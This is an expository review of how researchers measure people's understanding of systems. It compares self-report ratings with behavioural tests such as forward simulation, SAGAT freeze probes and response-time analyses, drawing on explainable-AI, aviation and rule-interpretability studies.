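# Objective behavioural measures and self-report in evaluating how well people understand a system

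## What it means to understand a system, and how it is measured

People who build or explain a system often claim that others can understand it. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and explainable AI (the field that tries to make AI systems intelligible to people) check such claims in two ways. One is self-report, in which people rate or describe their own understanding, satisfaction, preference or confidence. The other is objective behavioural measurement, which records what people do, such as the answers they give, the time they take and where they look. These behavioural measures are called objective because they do not depend on people's own judgement of their understanding.

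Suppose a bank's computer system rejects a loan applicant who earns 40,000 euros a year and owes 15,000. The bank sends a letter explaining that the debts were too high for the income. The applicant reads it and says "I understand," but cannot say whether the system would have approved someone with the same debts and an income of 44,000. The applicant's perceived understanding, which is how well they say they understand, is high. Their demonstrated understanding, which is how well they do when tested, is low, at least on this one question. Part of the reason may be that the letter never stated how much debt was too much, and the applicant may have meant only that they understood the letter's wording.

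### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and some locate it in mental representations that nobody can observe. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, avoid this dispute by proposing that evaluators treat understanding as a set of abilities, which studies can test because they show in behaviour. They sort these abilities into six clusters. The least demanding is recognising, which in the loan case means reading "declined" as a refusal. Assessing means noticing when a decision is unreasonable, and predicting means anticipating the decision on a new applicant. Intervening means working out which change, such as paying off a certain amount of debt, would produce a wanted outcome. Explaining means setting out the causes or parts behind a decision, and designing means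 specifying a system that would do the job. Many evaluators also care whether people can decide well with the system's advice and reject it when it is wrong, which draws on several of these abilities.

Speith and colleagues draw the clusters as a pyramid, but the order is loose. Someone can explain how a system reached an output but lack the background knowledge to judge whether it was appropriate, and someone who has watched enough decisions can predict the next one without knowing the mechanism. The ability that matters also depends on the person. In their example of a hiring system, a rejected candidate needs to assess whether a characteristic such as gender influenced one decision, while an outside auditor needs to predict whether the system's decisions as a whole will stay fair.

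*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) turns the proposal into a definition: a person understands something if and only if they have at least one of the abilities. Taken literally, this is too broad, because the loan applicant would pass just by recognising what the letter meant. The abilities view is useful only if evaluators specify which ability they mean before testing anyone.

A definition of understanding also has to allow for the difference between knowing how something works and being able to use it. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a research seminar, compare a driver, who can operate a car, with a mechanic, who knows how it works inside. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, call these abilities "enabledness" and knowledge "comprehension", each ranging from shallow to deep. They give the example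 of a short program that prints a counting song about 99 bottles. A reader with shallow comprehension knows that it prints the song, while one with deep comprehension notices that it will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness lets the reader make the count start at 77, and deep enabledness lets them rewrite the program to correct the grammar. Comprehension and enabledness usually grow together, but native speakers of English choose correctly between "I read" and "I am reading" even though they often cannot state the rule.

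*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that being able to predict a system does not necessarily amount to understanding it, since a person can observe and replicate a process without grasping its underlying workings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) suggests that knowing which inputs go with which outputs might be enough for most users in many cases. These views can both be right because people need different levels of understanding for different purposes. An applicant deciding whether to reapply needs to know little more than how debt and income relate to the decision. An engineer who has to repair the system needs to understand much more, and a high score on a prediction test would be weak evidence of that understanding.

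### Measures of what people do

In forward simulation, a person predicts what the system will output for a new input. For example, an evaluator might ask, "An applicant earns 44,000 euros and owes 15,000. Will the system approve or decline?" The evaluator then scores the reply against the ground truth, which here is the system's actual output. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, describes easier variants. In one, people pick which of several applicants will get the highest score; in another, they say only whether more income makes approval more likely. Researchers need these variants because few people can work through a large model in their heads, and a task that everyone fails cannot distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

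Counterfactual simulation starts from the outcome: "The system declined this applicant. By how much would the debts have to fall for it to approve?" Comprehension questions ask for facts about the system, such as "Does the system take the applicant's age into account?" Many of them are about which inputs matter most, because a common type of explanation, feature attribution, scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, often in a heatmap.

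To test error detection, an evaluator might show people ten of a system's decisions and ask which are mistakes. A more practical test of the same ability is to have people make decisions with the system's help. If they follow its advice when it is wrong, they show overreliance.

Response time is the number of seconds between when a question appears and when the person answers it. Evaluators need to measure accuracy too, because a quick answer can come from a clear explanation or a careless reader. Eye tracking uses a camera to record where people look and for how long. An evaluator of the loan letter, for example, might compute the share of reading time spent on the debt figure. This is direct evidence of attention but only indirect evidence of understanding. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, suggest click logs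 as a cheaper record of behaviour than eye tracking.

### Ratings, preferences and mixed forms

On a rating scale, people mark how much they agree with a statement, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Rong and colleagues quote "I understand this decision algorithm" as a typical item. Stumpf and colleagues give another, "I can predict how the model will behave", where people rate their own ability to do what forward simulation tests.

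The best-known instrument is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, developed by the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues, which measures how satisfied people are with an explanation they received. Mangold and colleagues, who reviewed 65 user studies, know of no other validated questionnaire for satisfaction with explanations of AI, meaning one whose questions researchers have checked against what they claim to measure. But satisfaction differs from understanding, and even from perceived understanding. A courteous letter that teaches the applicant nothing might still score highly. Stumpf and colleagues remark that scales for self-reported understanding have received much less attention.

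In preference items, people make a choice, such as which of two letters they would rather receive. In confidence items, they report how sure they are, either of their understanding in general or of one particular answer.

An evaluator can combine self-report and behaviour in one item by asking for a confidence rating with each scored answer: "Will the system approve or decline? How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?" The evaluator can then compute calibration. In the strict sense, this is the match between confidence and accuracy, so a well-calibrated person who is 80% sure of every answer gets 80% of them right. In a looser sense, it is the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which specialists call resolution or discrimination. A person who averages 80% confidence on right answers and 50% on wrong ones has some sense of which answers to doubt, while a person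 who averages 80% on both has none, even if 80% of their answers are right. Stumpf and colleagues advise analysing performance on individual questions instead of adding up the right answers, because some questions require more understanding than others.

Some researchers fold the pair into a single number. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, describe one such score, for the soundness of a person's mental model (their internal picture of how the system works):

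soundness = Σ (correctness × confidence), summed over all questions.

If a score adds the confidence ratings for right answers and subtracts those for wrong ones, a person with two right answers at confidence 5 and 3 and a wrong one at confidence 4 scores 5 + 3 − 4 = 4. Another person with three right answers at confidence 1, 1 and 2 also scores 4. The score is meant to penalise confident errors, but it can be the same for a confident person who gets an answer wrong and a less confident person who gets everything right.

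Free description is mixed in another way. The evaluator asks, "In your own words, how does the system decide?", and trained coders mark the answer against the true rule. The mark depends on the coders' judgement, though not on the participant's opinion of their own understanding, so researchers usually have at least two people code the same answers and report how far they agree.

### What "objective" does and does not mean

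A behavioural measure is objective in how it is scored. Once an evaluator has fixed the questions and the answer key, participants' opinions of their own understanding do not affect their scores. The choice of which ability to test, and which task and cases to use, is still a matter of judgement.

The choice of test can decide the result, even when every test is objective. Rong and colleagues report an experiment by Arora and colleagues that used two objective tests. Forward simulation showed no significant benefit from explanations, but a task in which people had to change the input to alter the system's output revealed differences. An evaluator who ran only the first test would have concluded that the explanations did nothing. The difficulty grows when evaluators use a proxy task, a simplified substitute for the task people will actually perform with the system. Rong and colleagues warn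 that even slight differences between the proxy and the real task may invalidate the findings.

Researchers also have to choose the ground truth. In forward simulation, the correct answer is whatever the system outputs, so a participant who expects a sensible decision is marked wrong whenever the system makes a bad one. If the aim is to learn whether people make good lending decisions, the ground truth is whether the borrower would repay, and Stumpf and colleagues point out that lenders never learn this about the people they refuse.

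### Reading the numbers

The chance level is the score that guessing would produce. If each participant predicts ten loan decisions, and approval and refusal are equally common, the chance level is 5 out of 10. If the system approves 80% of applicants, a participant can get about 8 right by answering "approve" every time, without understanding anything about the system.

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. If three people score 4, 6 and 8, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If readers of one letter average 7 and readers of another average 6, with a standard deviation of 2, then d is 0.5. By convention, researchers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

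Correlation shows how closely two measures rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the people who scored 4, 6 and 8 rate their understanding at 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1. If they give 4, 5 and 3 instead, it is −0.5.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences between people rather than chance, so at a reliability of 0.75, three quarters of the variation is real. Short quizzes tend to be less reliable than long ones, and an unreliable quiz will correlate weakly with ratings even when what they measure is closely related. Statisticians can correct for this. Validity is whether a measure captures what the evaluator wants to measure. A quiz on the bank's opening hours could be very reliable but would have no validity as a test of understanding the loan system. Lai and colleagues add the narrower idea of content validity, or coverage.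 For example, ten questions that vary only the income don't test understanding of the role of debt.

### The case for each kind of measure

One argument for preferring objective measures to self-report is that understanding a system means being able to do something with it. People can sincerely report an understanding that they cannot put to use, as psychologists have found with the illusion of explanatory depth (overconfidence in one's grasp of how things work). Self-report also makes explanations in general look more helpful than tests do. Among the papers in which Rong and colleagues could compare explanations with no explanation, eight found that people rated their understanding higher with explanations and three did not. On tests of understanding, eight papers found a gain and seven found no gain, a loss or a mixed result, with four papers counted in both groups because their results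 differed by method or task.

Defenders of self-report can reply that a test samples a few questions on one task, and that with the wrong task it precisely measures something irrelevant. People can report confusion about parts of a system that the test did not cover. Their beliefs about their own understanding also have effects, even when those beliefs are wrong. Stumpf and colleagues note that overconfidence can lead people to overuse a system and underconfidence can lead them to neglect it. To predict these effects, an evaluator has to ask people how well they think they understand the system.

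Lai and colleagues do not call either self-report or objective measures superior, because self-report may measure attitudes while objective measures capture behaviour. They object that researchers often do not explain which kind they chose and why, and do not keep the two distinct in their claims. This objection is easier to accept than their neutrality, because users' ratings are only indirect evidence for a developer's claim that users can predict a system or catch its errors.

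### What studies measure in practice

Many papers that propose a method of explanation never test it on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with explainability keywords. Only 253 of them also used terms for human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, had run some kind of study with people. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the search missed papers that described their experiments in other words. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences found that one in five had tested their methods on people.

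The existing studies vary in quality. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. Pičulin and colleagues criticise the lack of baselines and of placebic explanations, which look like explanations but carry no useful information. Without such a control, an evaluator cannot tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or simply to receiving one.

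Most of the measures in the review by Mangold and colleagues are questionnaires. They found 18 questionnaires on understandability, 5 of them validated, and one interview. They also found 15 questionnaires on satisfaction, 1 of them validated. Eye tracking and brain recordings appeared only in certain instances. Questionnaires are so common partly because the review defines understandability as the *perceived* ease of understanding a system, so testing whether people can predict what the system will do does not count.

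Lai and colleagues looked at more than 80 papers on people who make decisions with AI assistance, and there tests outnumber ratings:

| Measure | Papers |
|---|---|
| Time taken on the task | 17 |
| Forward simulation | 13 |
| Self-rated understanding | 9 |
| Comprehension quiz | 4 |
| Description of the system, marked for correctness | 3 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 2 |
| Naming the important inputs | 2 |
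| Detecting the system's errors | 1 |

Time is the most common measure, but researchers mostly used it to see whether assistance made people faster, and seldom as a sign of understanding. Forward simulation is used far more often than the other tests of understanding, so much of what the field knows about demonstrated understanding concerns only the ability to predict a system's output.

In the survey by Rong and colleagues, 25 papers tested participants' understanding and 22 asked participants to rate their own. Only 9 did both, which is necessary to check whether the people who said they understood actually did.

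## Situation awareness of pilots and operators

Aviation researchers were comparing ratings with tests by the 1990s, well before explainable AI became a separate field. They wanted to know whether pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators had good situation awareness, meaning an up-to-date grasp of what is happening around them and about to happen.

The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels, and most later work uses this division. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, illustrate it with an air traffic controller. At level 1, perception, the controller notices which aircraft are in the airspace and where they are. At level 2, comprehension, the controller works out where each aircraft intends to go and what the weather means for it. At level 3, projection, the controller foresees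 whether two courses will cross.

Situation awareness means knowing the current state of something that changes from minute to minute, so it differs from knowing how a system works. A controller can know the radar equipment thoroughly and still lose track of an aircraft. Measuring situation awareness poses the same problem, though, because operators can believe they know everything relevant when they don't.

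### The freeze method

Endsley's test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), dates from 1988 and usually takes place in a simulator. Before the session, researchers interview experts about the operator's goals, the decisions those goals require and the information each decision needs. They use the answers to write questions at all three levels of situation awareness.

The researchers freeze the simulation at a random moment and blank the screens, and the operator answers questions from memory. An air traffic controller might have to mark each aircraft's position on an empty map, say which aircraft have left their assigned course, and name any pair that will soon come too close. The researchers score the answers against the simulator's state at the freeze, or against the answers of experts who knew the full situation. The simulation then resumes until the next freeze.

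*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, collects the published rules for freezing a task to question the operator. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into the task, with later ones every three to six minutes. Each should last no more than two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions. Researchers should also avoid combining the three levels of situation awareness into one score. A controller who places 9 of 12 aircraft correctly but spots only one of three coming conflicts scores 75% on perception and 33% on projection, and a combined score would hide the poor projection, which is the more dangerous weakness.

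### The rating method

The most popular self-report instrument is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor published in 1990. After the task, the operator gives ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three of them concern the demand on attention (how unstable, complex and variable the situation was). Four concern the supply of attention (alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity), and three concern understanding (the quantity and quality of the information, and familiarity with the situation). With U, D and S as the sums of the ratings for understanding, demand and supply, the score is

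SART = U − (D − S).

*The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior* reports an experiment with inexperienced pilots in a flight simulator. When the pilots only had to fly, they averaged 6.3 for demand, 17.7 for supply and 21.5 for the total awareness score. Understanding must therefore have averaged about 10.1, since 10.1 − (6.3 − 17.7) = 21.5. When they also had a second task, the total fell to 18.0, mainly because they found the flight more demanding. Demand rose by 4.4 points, which lowered the total, and supply rose by 1.6, which raised it. Understanding fell by only about 0.7, a change that was not statistically significant.

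The formula can also give very different operators the same score. An operator who was fully alert in an easy situation but did not understand it could give the lowest ratings for understanding and demand and the highest for supply, which scores 3 − (3 − 28) = 28. An operator who was fully alert in a very hard situation and understood it completely could give the highest ratings for everything, which scores 21 − (21 − 28) = 28.

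Green and colleagues repeat a common criticism of SART, that it largely measures mental workload. Workload and awareness are related, so a workload score can look like a measure of awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But individuals differed widely, so an evaluator who inferred awareness from workload could misjudge many people even if the estimate for the group was roughly right.

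### Studies that used both

In early comparisons, SAGAT and SART seldom agreed. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues summarise three of these studies in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*. A 1998 study of fighter pilots found no correlation between the two measures. A 2000 study gave air traffic controllers a traditional display and an enhanced one. SAGAT scores differed between the displays, but SART ratings did not differ significantly. Controllers who perceived more also gave higher SART ratings overall, but those who did better on comprehension and projection rated their understanding lower. In the third study, air defence teams worked through an easy and a hard scenario. Both measures distinguished the scenarios, but they did not correlate significantly with each other, and SART was related to a standard workload questionnaire.

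Salmon and colleagues compared a freeze test, SART and an interview about critical moments on a military planning task. None of the three correlated significantly with the others, and only the freeze test correlated with how well people planned.

That result favours the freeze test, but performance is an imperfect way to decide between measures of awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled the results of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. In one SAGAT study, a new fighter aircraft improved pilots' awareness, but their missions were still unsatisfactory, partly because they had not fully adapted their tactics. SART ratings can also correlate with performance even if awareness was poor, because people who have just succeeded tend to rate their awareness more favourably.

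Endsley pooled the comparisons in a 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*. According to Moens and colleagues, some of the included studies found moderate correlations between SART and tests of awareness, but most found no significant correlation. Among other rating scales, those with direct questions about the three levels of awareness gave inconsistent results, and one for train drivers correlated positively with SAGAT in a single study. In process control, a SAGAT variant for control rooms did not correlate with SART.

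Endsley concludes that SART has low validity and reflects operators' confidence and workload. A study of another method, which asks people factual questions and how sure they are of their answers, supports the point about confidence. It found that SART scores correlated positively with how sure people were and negatively with how accurate they were. Unreliable tests may nevertheless explain part of the weak agreement between SART and SAGAT. Moens and colleagues report a study of nursing students in which the reliability of SAGAT ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and they found no reliability figures for SART.

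In *Will You Be Aware?* (2025), 30 people wearing augmented-reality displays went through 60 incidents, and researchers used questions to label each person's awareness as good or poor. The labels had a correlation of 0.26 with SART, a self-rating questionnaire, so the two shared about 7% of their variation. Stricter labelling gave a correlation of 0.15, which was not significant. The paper treats this as a reason to prefer the first labels, but that reasoning works only if SART is itself a sound measure of awareness.

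Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 31 people use a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots towards a target and away from hazards. Each five-minute task was paused twice for 14 SAGAT questions and followed by a SART questionnaire. People with higher SAGAT scores tended to bring the robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 with the remaining distance), while SART had no significant correlation with distance. SAGAT and SART scores had a correlation of −0.51, meaning that people who knew more tended to rate their awareness lower. Wattearachchi and colleagues interpret this as agreement between the two measures, which contradicts the result unless the minus sign is a misprint. They also concentrated on participants' second attempts, partly because more correlations were significant there, so the correlations they report are probably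 too strong.

### Objections to the freeze method

Freezing a task to ask questions may interfere with it. A pilot who has spent two minutes answering questions, for example, may fly differently afterwards. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) covers 243 studies, and none of the 11 that checked found that freezes harmed performance or increased workload. Participants in some studies still complained about the disruption. These findings also leave open whether freezes make people more aware of their surroundings without changing how well they perform.

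The questions themselves could have this effect. If the first freeze includes a question about fuel, the operator learns that fuel matters and may watch the gauge more closely. A question can also prompt operators to recall something they would not have thought of unaided. Random timing and a wide range of questions make it harder to prepare for the next freeze, but they don't remove the problem. Moens and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the method changes the awareness it is meant to measure.

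Critics also object that a test with blank screens rewards memory. A good controller may not memorize an aircraft's altitude, because reading it off the screen takes half a second. However, Endsley's review found no relation between SAGAT scores and working memory. This suggests that the test doesn't merely rank people by working memory, but it doesn't show that operators need to remember everything the questions ask about.

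The psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues avoided blank screens with the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which operators answer questions, called real-time probes, while the task continues. In an air traffic version, the controller's telephone rings, and the time the controller takes to pick it up indicates workload. The caller then asks, for example, which of two aircraft is higher. The time the controller takes to answer correctly measures awareness. A controller who knows the altitudes can reply at once, one who knows where to look needs a moment longer, and one who knows neither has to search.

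Real-time probes also have problems. Performance suffered or workload rose in 6 of the 15 studies that checked, though one construction study found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT. Response times also correlate with workload. Operators can postpone a question until they are less busy, so the method may miss the moments when awareness is worst.

Endsley also compared how often each method detected a difference in awareness that researchers had expected to find. SPAM did so in 64% of studies, and SAGAT in 85.5% of 152 studies and 94% of the 64 that followed the recommended procedure. These percentages may be too high, since researchers are less likely to publish studies that don't find the expected difference. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, make a related criticism of Endsley's figures on awareness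 and performance, which relied on statistical significance to select and score results. Endsley also has a stake in the comparison, having invented SAGAT, although many other researchers ran the studies.

The evidence still favours SAGAT over SART as a test of what operators know. SAGAT's weakest point is the choice of questions, which depends on expert judgement. Moens and colleagues recommend that researchers always publish their questions so that others can check them.

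### The case for ratings

SART takes a few minutes, costs almost nothing and uses the same ten ratings for a pilot, a nurse or a plant operator. It also works when nobody can stop the task. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) adds that every member of a team can fill in a form, whereas a freeze test requires a simulation. Military evaluators often test equipment in realistic exercises that a freeze would spoil. Green and colleagues accept ratings in these exercises for equipment that might affect awareness but was not designed to improve it. For equipment that is designed to improve it, they want an objective test, in a simulator or a short separate exercise if necessary.

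Brain recordings may eventually weaken this practical argument. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025) reported a laboratory study of 29 people in which an engagement index computed from the brain's electrical activity predicted SAGAT scores, even after controlling for workload and task difficulty.

A better argument for ratings is that operators act on the awareness they think they have. A pilot who feels lost will look again or ask, but has no reason to check the aircraft's position when feeling sure of it. *Skilled and Unaware* (2017), a study of teams, found that actual knowledge of the situation always mattered, but feeling less aware sometimes helped because it led people to regulate their behaviour.

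Confidence is a poor substitute for the test, however. *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness* used SAGAT with 40 nurses who decide which emergency patients to treat first. Only 4 of them got all four parts right, but 20 said they were very or extremely confident. These totals don't show whether the confident nurses did well.

The argument from confidence is also a better reason to ask operators directly how confident they are than to use SART. None of SART's ten ratings is about how sure operators are of their picture of the situation, and the total mixes whatever confidence it captures with workload. If operators rated their confidence in each SAGAT answer, the ratings would show which mistakes an operator would act on without checking.

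### Awareness of robots and AI systems

Automation gave researchers a reason to extend these methods beyond cockpits. In an early experiment by Endsley, operators understood the situation less well when a system was fully automated than when they did some or all of the work themselves. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah applied the three levels of situation awareness to explainable AI in 2020. In their framework, a user at the first level knows what the AI system did, at the second why it did it, and at the third what it would do next or in other circumstances. They propose testing users with SAGAT-style questions. At the third level, such a test comes close to forward simulation.

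Recent studies have used the freeze method mostly with robots, because a robot's situation keeps changing. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people worked with unmanned ground vehicles. Five times per trial, they answered three questions about each vehicle, one for each level of situation awareness. Their average score rose from 22 out of 30 in the first trial to 24 in the second, a gain of borderline statistical significance.

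In the swarm experiment by Wattearachchi and colleagues, participants were asked such things as where the robots were, how fast they were moving and how many would soon be lost, but not how their search algorithm chose a direction. Someone could score well by watching the screen closely, without being able to explain why the swarm had turned.

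## Response times in reading rule-based explanations

When readers can look at an explanation while they answer questions about it, their response time indicates how hard the explanation is to use, because they can often reach the right answer by taking longer. In other settings, response time can indicate what someone already knows. An air traffic controller who answers a question at once, for example, probably knew the answer already. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured response time, accuracy and rated difficulty to find out what makes a set of if-then rules hard to follow.

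### Rules about aliens

The researchers recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Some participants read that a machine-learning system had worked out which foods a group of aliens liked, and others that it had worked out which medicines the aliens needed. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. The system was fictional, and the researchers wrote its rules by hand to resemble those that real systems learn.

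For each question, the screen showed three observations about one alien, the rules for that alien, and a list of the foods in each category, such as grains and vegetables. A simplified rule might be "if it is the weekend and the alien is laughing, then vegetables or grains". In the simulation task, participants chose foods that would satisfy the alien. In the verification task, they saw a recommended meal, such as rice and carrots, and judged whether it would satisfy the alien. In the counterfactual task, they also saw a change to one observation, such as "raining" in place of "weekend", and judged whether it would change the alien's satisfaction with the meal. The group had started in 2018 with only the verification task.

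The study had three pairs of experiments, each with one about food and one about medicine, and each participant took part in one experiment. In the first pair, the researchers varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's conclusion (2 or 5). In the second, they varied the number of newly defined concepts, which they call cognitive chunks. For example, a line might define "festive" as "weekend and laughing", so that later rules need only the word "festive". Participants saw 1, 3 or 5 such concepts, either named in this way or written out in full wherever they occurred. In the third, the researchers varied how many times the observed terms appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5.

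After each answer, and before learning whether it was right, participants rated the difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The researchers told them to put accuracy first and speed second. In pilot studies, time limits had made accuracy much worse, because people guessed as the time ran out.

### How far each measure moved

The table shows the effect of each change, first for medicine and then for food. The figures come from the regression weights that Lage and colleagues report. For instance, each extra concept added 6.04 seconds in the medicine experiment, so going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds. The last column gives the accuracy expected of someone who would otherwise get 90% right.

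| Change | Extra seconds | Extra rated difficulty | Accuracy, if otherwise 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rules instead of 2 | 9 / 8 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 92% / 90% |
| 5 terms in each conclusion instead of 2 | 7 / 5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 86% / 86% |
| 5 new concepts instead of 1 | 24 / 24 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 89% / 89% |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13 / −8 | −0.2 / −0.1 | 88% / 88% |
| Observed terms repeated 5 times instead of 2 | 6 / 3 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 91% / 89% |
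| Verification instead of simulation* | 11 / 4 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 96% / 94% |
| Counterfactual instead of simulation* | 21 / 14 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 69% / 62% |

*In the experiments on length.

New concepts slowed people most, and their effect on response time was significant in both domains. People were also significantly faster in both domains when concepts were written out in full, although the researchers had expected this to slow them down. Looking up a definition apparently took longer than reading a longer line. According to the paper's tables, the number of rules and the length of their conclusions significantly affected response time only in the medicine experiment, but the paper's text reverses the two domains. Repeated terms had no significant effect on any measure.

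The effects of concepts and length are not fully comparable, because participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer but could skip rules that did not apply. They therefore had to reason more when there were five concepts, and mostly had to search more when there were ten rules.

None of these changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which led people to slow down to stay accurate. Their selection of participants probably also contributed, because they excluded anyone who could not answer a set of practice questions. This left 367 of the 900, and people who already reason well with such rules have little room to differ in accuracy. Longer conclusions still lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both domains, so the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that accuracy stayed the same. The medicine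 result missed significance only because the researchers applied a strict correction for running many tests.

### Whether the ratings followed the times

Changes to the rules had similar effects on difficulty ratings and response times. New concepts had the largest effect on both and repeated terms the smallest, and people responded faster and rated the task easier when concepts were written out. An evaluator with only the ratings would have ranked the properties of the rules in much the same order. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), the conference version of the work, suggests that ratings might therefore replace more expensive measures.

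Participants received a flat 3 dollars for an experiment that took about 19 minutes on average, so spending longer on a question lowered their hourly pay. They may have rated slower questions as harder partly for that reason, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the ratings.

Difficulty ratings and response times diverged when the task changed. In all six experiments, verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation, but people rated it at most 0.17 points harder and tended to get more answers right. They probably spent some of the extra time reading the recommended meal and checking it against the list of foods. Accuracy on the two tasks is not strictly comparable, since a yes-or-no question is easier to guess. In the medicine experiment on new concepts, people answered counterfactual questions faster than verification questions but rated them harder and got more of them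 wrong. The ratings there matched errors better than time, even though nobody had yet told participants which answers were wrong.

In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught 99 people rules for classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti, using one of four versions of the explanations, then tested them on new examples without the explanations. Grouping details that led to the same result, such as "water or mud", improved accuracy over the full explanation. A version that also left out irrelevant details made people faster as well. Neither people's confidence nor their ratings of the explanations' usefulness differed significantly between versions. The researchers attribute the faster responses to the removal of details, but the group that had only this change was not significantly faster than the others, perhaps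 because it had just 15 people.

The ratings may have differed between the experiments because each participant in the alien experiments saw both easy and hard rules and could compare them, while those who classified plants saw only one version of the explanations. Those who classified plants could judge their own answers to some extent, since their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 on right answers and 69 on wrong ones.

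### What a longer time can mean

Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because readers may be slow when the material is difficult or long, or when they are being careful or are confused. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and chose again. Compared with no explanation, the second choice took 1.9 times as long when the important features were highlighted, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation. People had to read the written explanation before choosing again, so the extra time is not good evidence that the text made the decision four times as hard.

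Fast responses are also ambiguous. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that clinicians who saw a decision tool's advice with an explanation took a median of 38 seconds when they agreed with it and 84 when they did not. The researchers interpret the quick agreement as overreliance, but the times alone can't rule out that the advice was plainly right in those cases.

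People who take longer can even give better answers. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people who spent longer on questions about an AI agent's goals were somewhat more accurate (correlation 0.325). A harder question can make everyone slower and less accurate, while among people answering the same questions, the slower ones can be more accurate because they take more care. Eye movements can also help show where in the explanation a reader got stuck, which can't be seen from total time.

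Lage and colleagues dealt with two of these problems. They counted times only for correct answers, which excludes careless guesses but also people who thought for a minute and still answered wrongly. They also standardised times by subtracting each person's average. Suppose one participant takes 20 seconds with short rules and 30 with long ones, and another takes 50 and 60. Subtracting their averages of 25 and 55 gives −5 and +5 for both, which removes the 30-second difference between the two people and leaves the ten-second increase from short rules to long ones.

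Differences between people can easily hide the effect under study. In the experiment on changing one's mind, a person one standard deviation slower than average took about 50% longer to decide, while a task one standard deviation slower than average took only about 9% longer. Adjusting for these differences does not remove the effect of practice, so researchers also vary the order of the questions.

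### Trading speed for accuracy

People can usually work faster if they accept more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. If readers are both slower and less accurate with one format than with another, that format is probably harder to use. If they are slower but more accurate, they may simply have been more careful with it.

Some researchers combine response time and accuracy by dividing the average time for correct answers by the proportion correct, which gives the inverse efficiency score. Suppose readers get 90% of answers correct in an average of 20 seconds with format A, and 95% in 40 seconds with format B. The scores are 20 / 0.90 = 22.2 and 40 / 0.95 = 42.1, and since lower is better, A scores much better. But if each error takes ten minutes to fix, the expected total time per question is 20 + 0.10 × 600 = 80 seconds with A and 40 + 0.05 × 600 = 70 seconds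 with B, so B is better. The two formats are equal when an error takes 400 seconds to fix, because B takes 20 seconds longer per question and prevents one error in every 20 questions.

Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*, notes that the score's inventors, Townsend and Ashby, advised against using it when people might be trading speed for accuracy. The score can also end up measuring mostly time. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures*, which examined tests of people's sense of number, found that it correlated much more strongly with response time than with accuracy. An alternative, the balanced integration score, puts accuracy and time on a common scale and subtracts one from the other. This weights them equally, which may not be right for a hospital or a bank.

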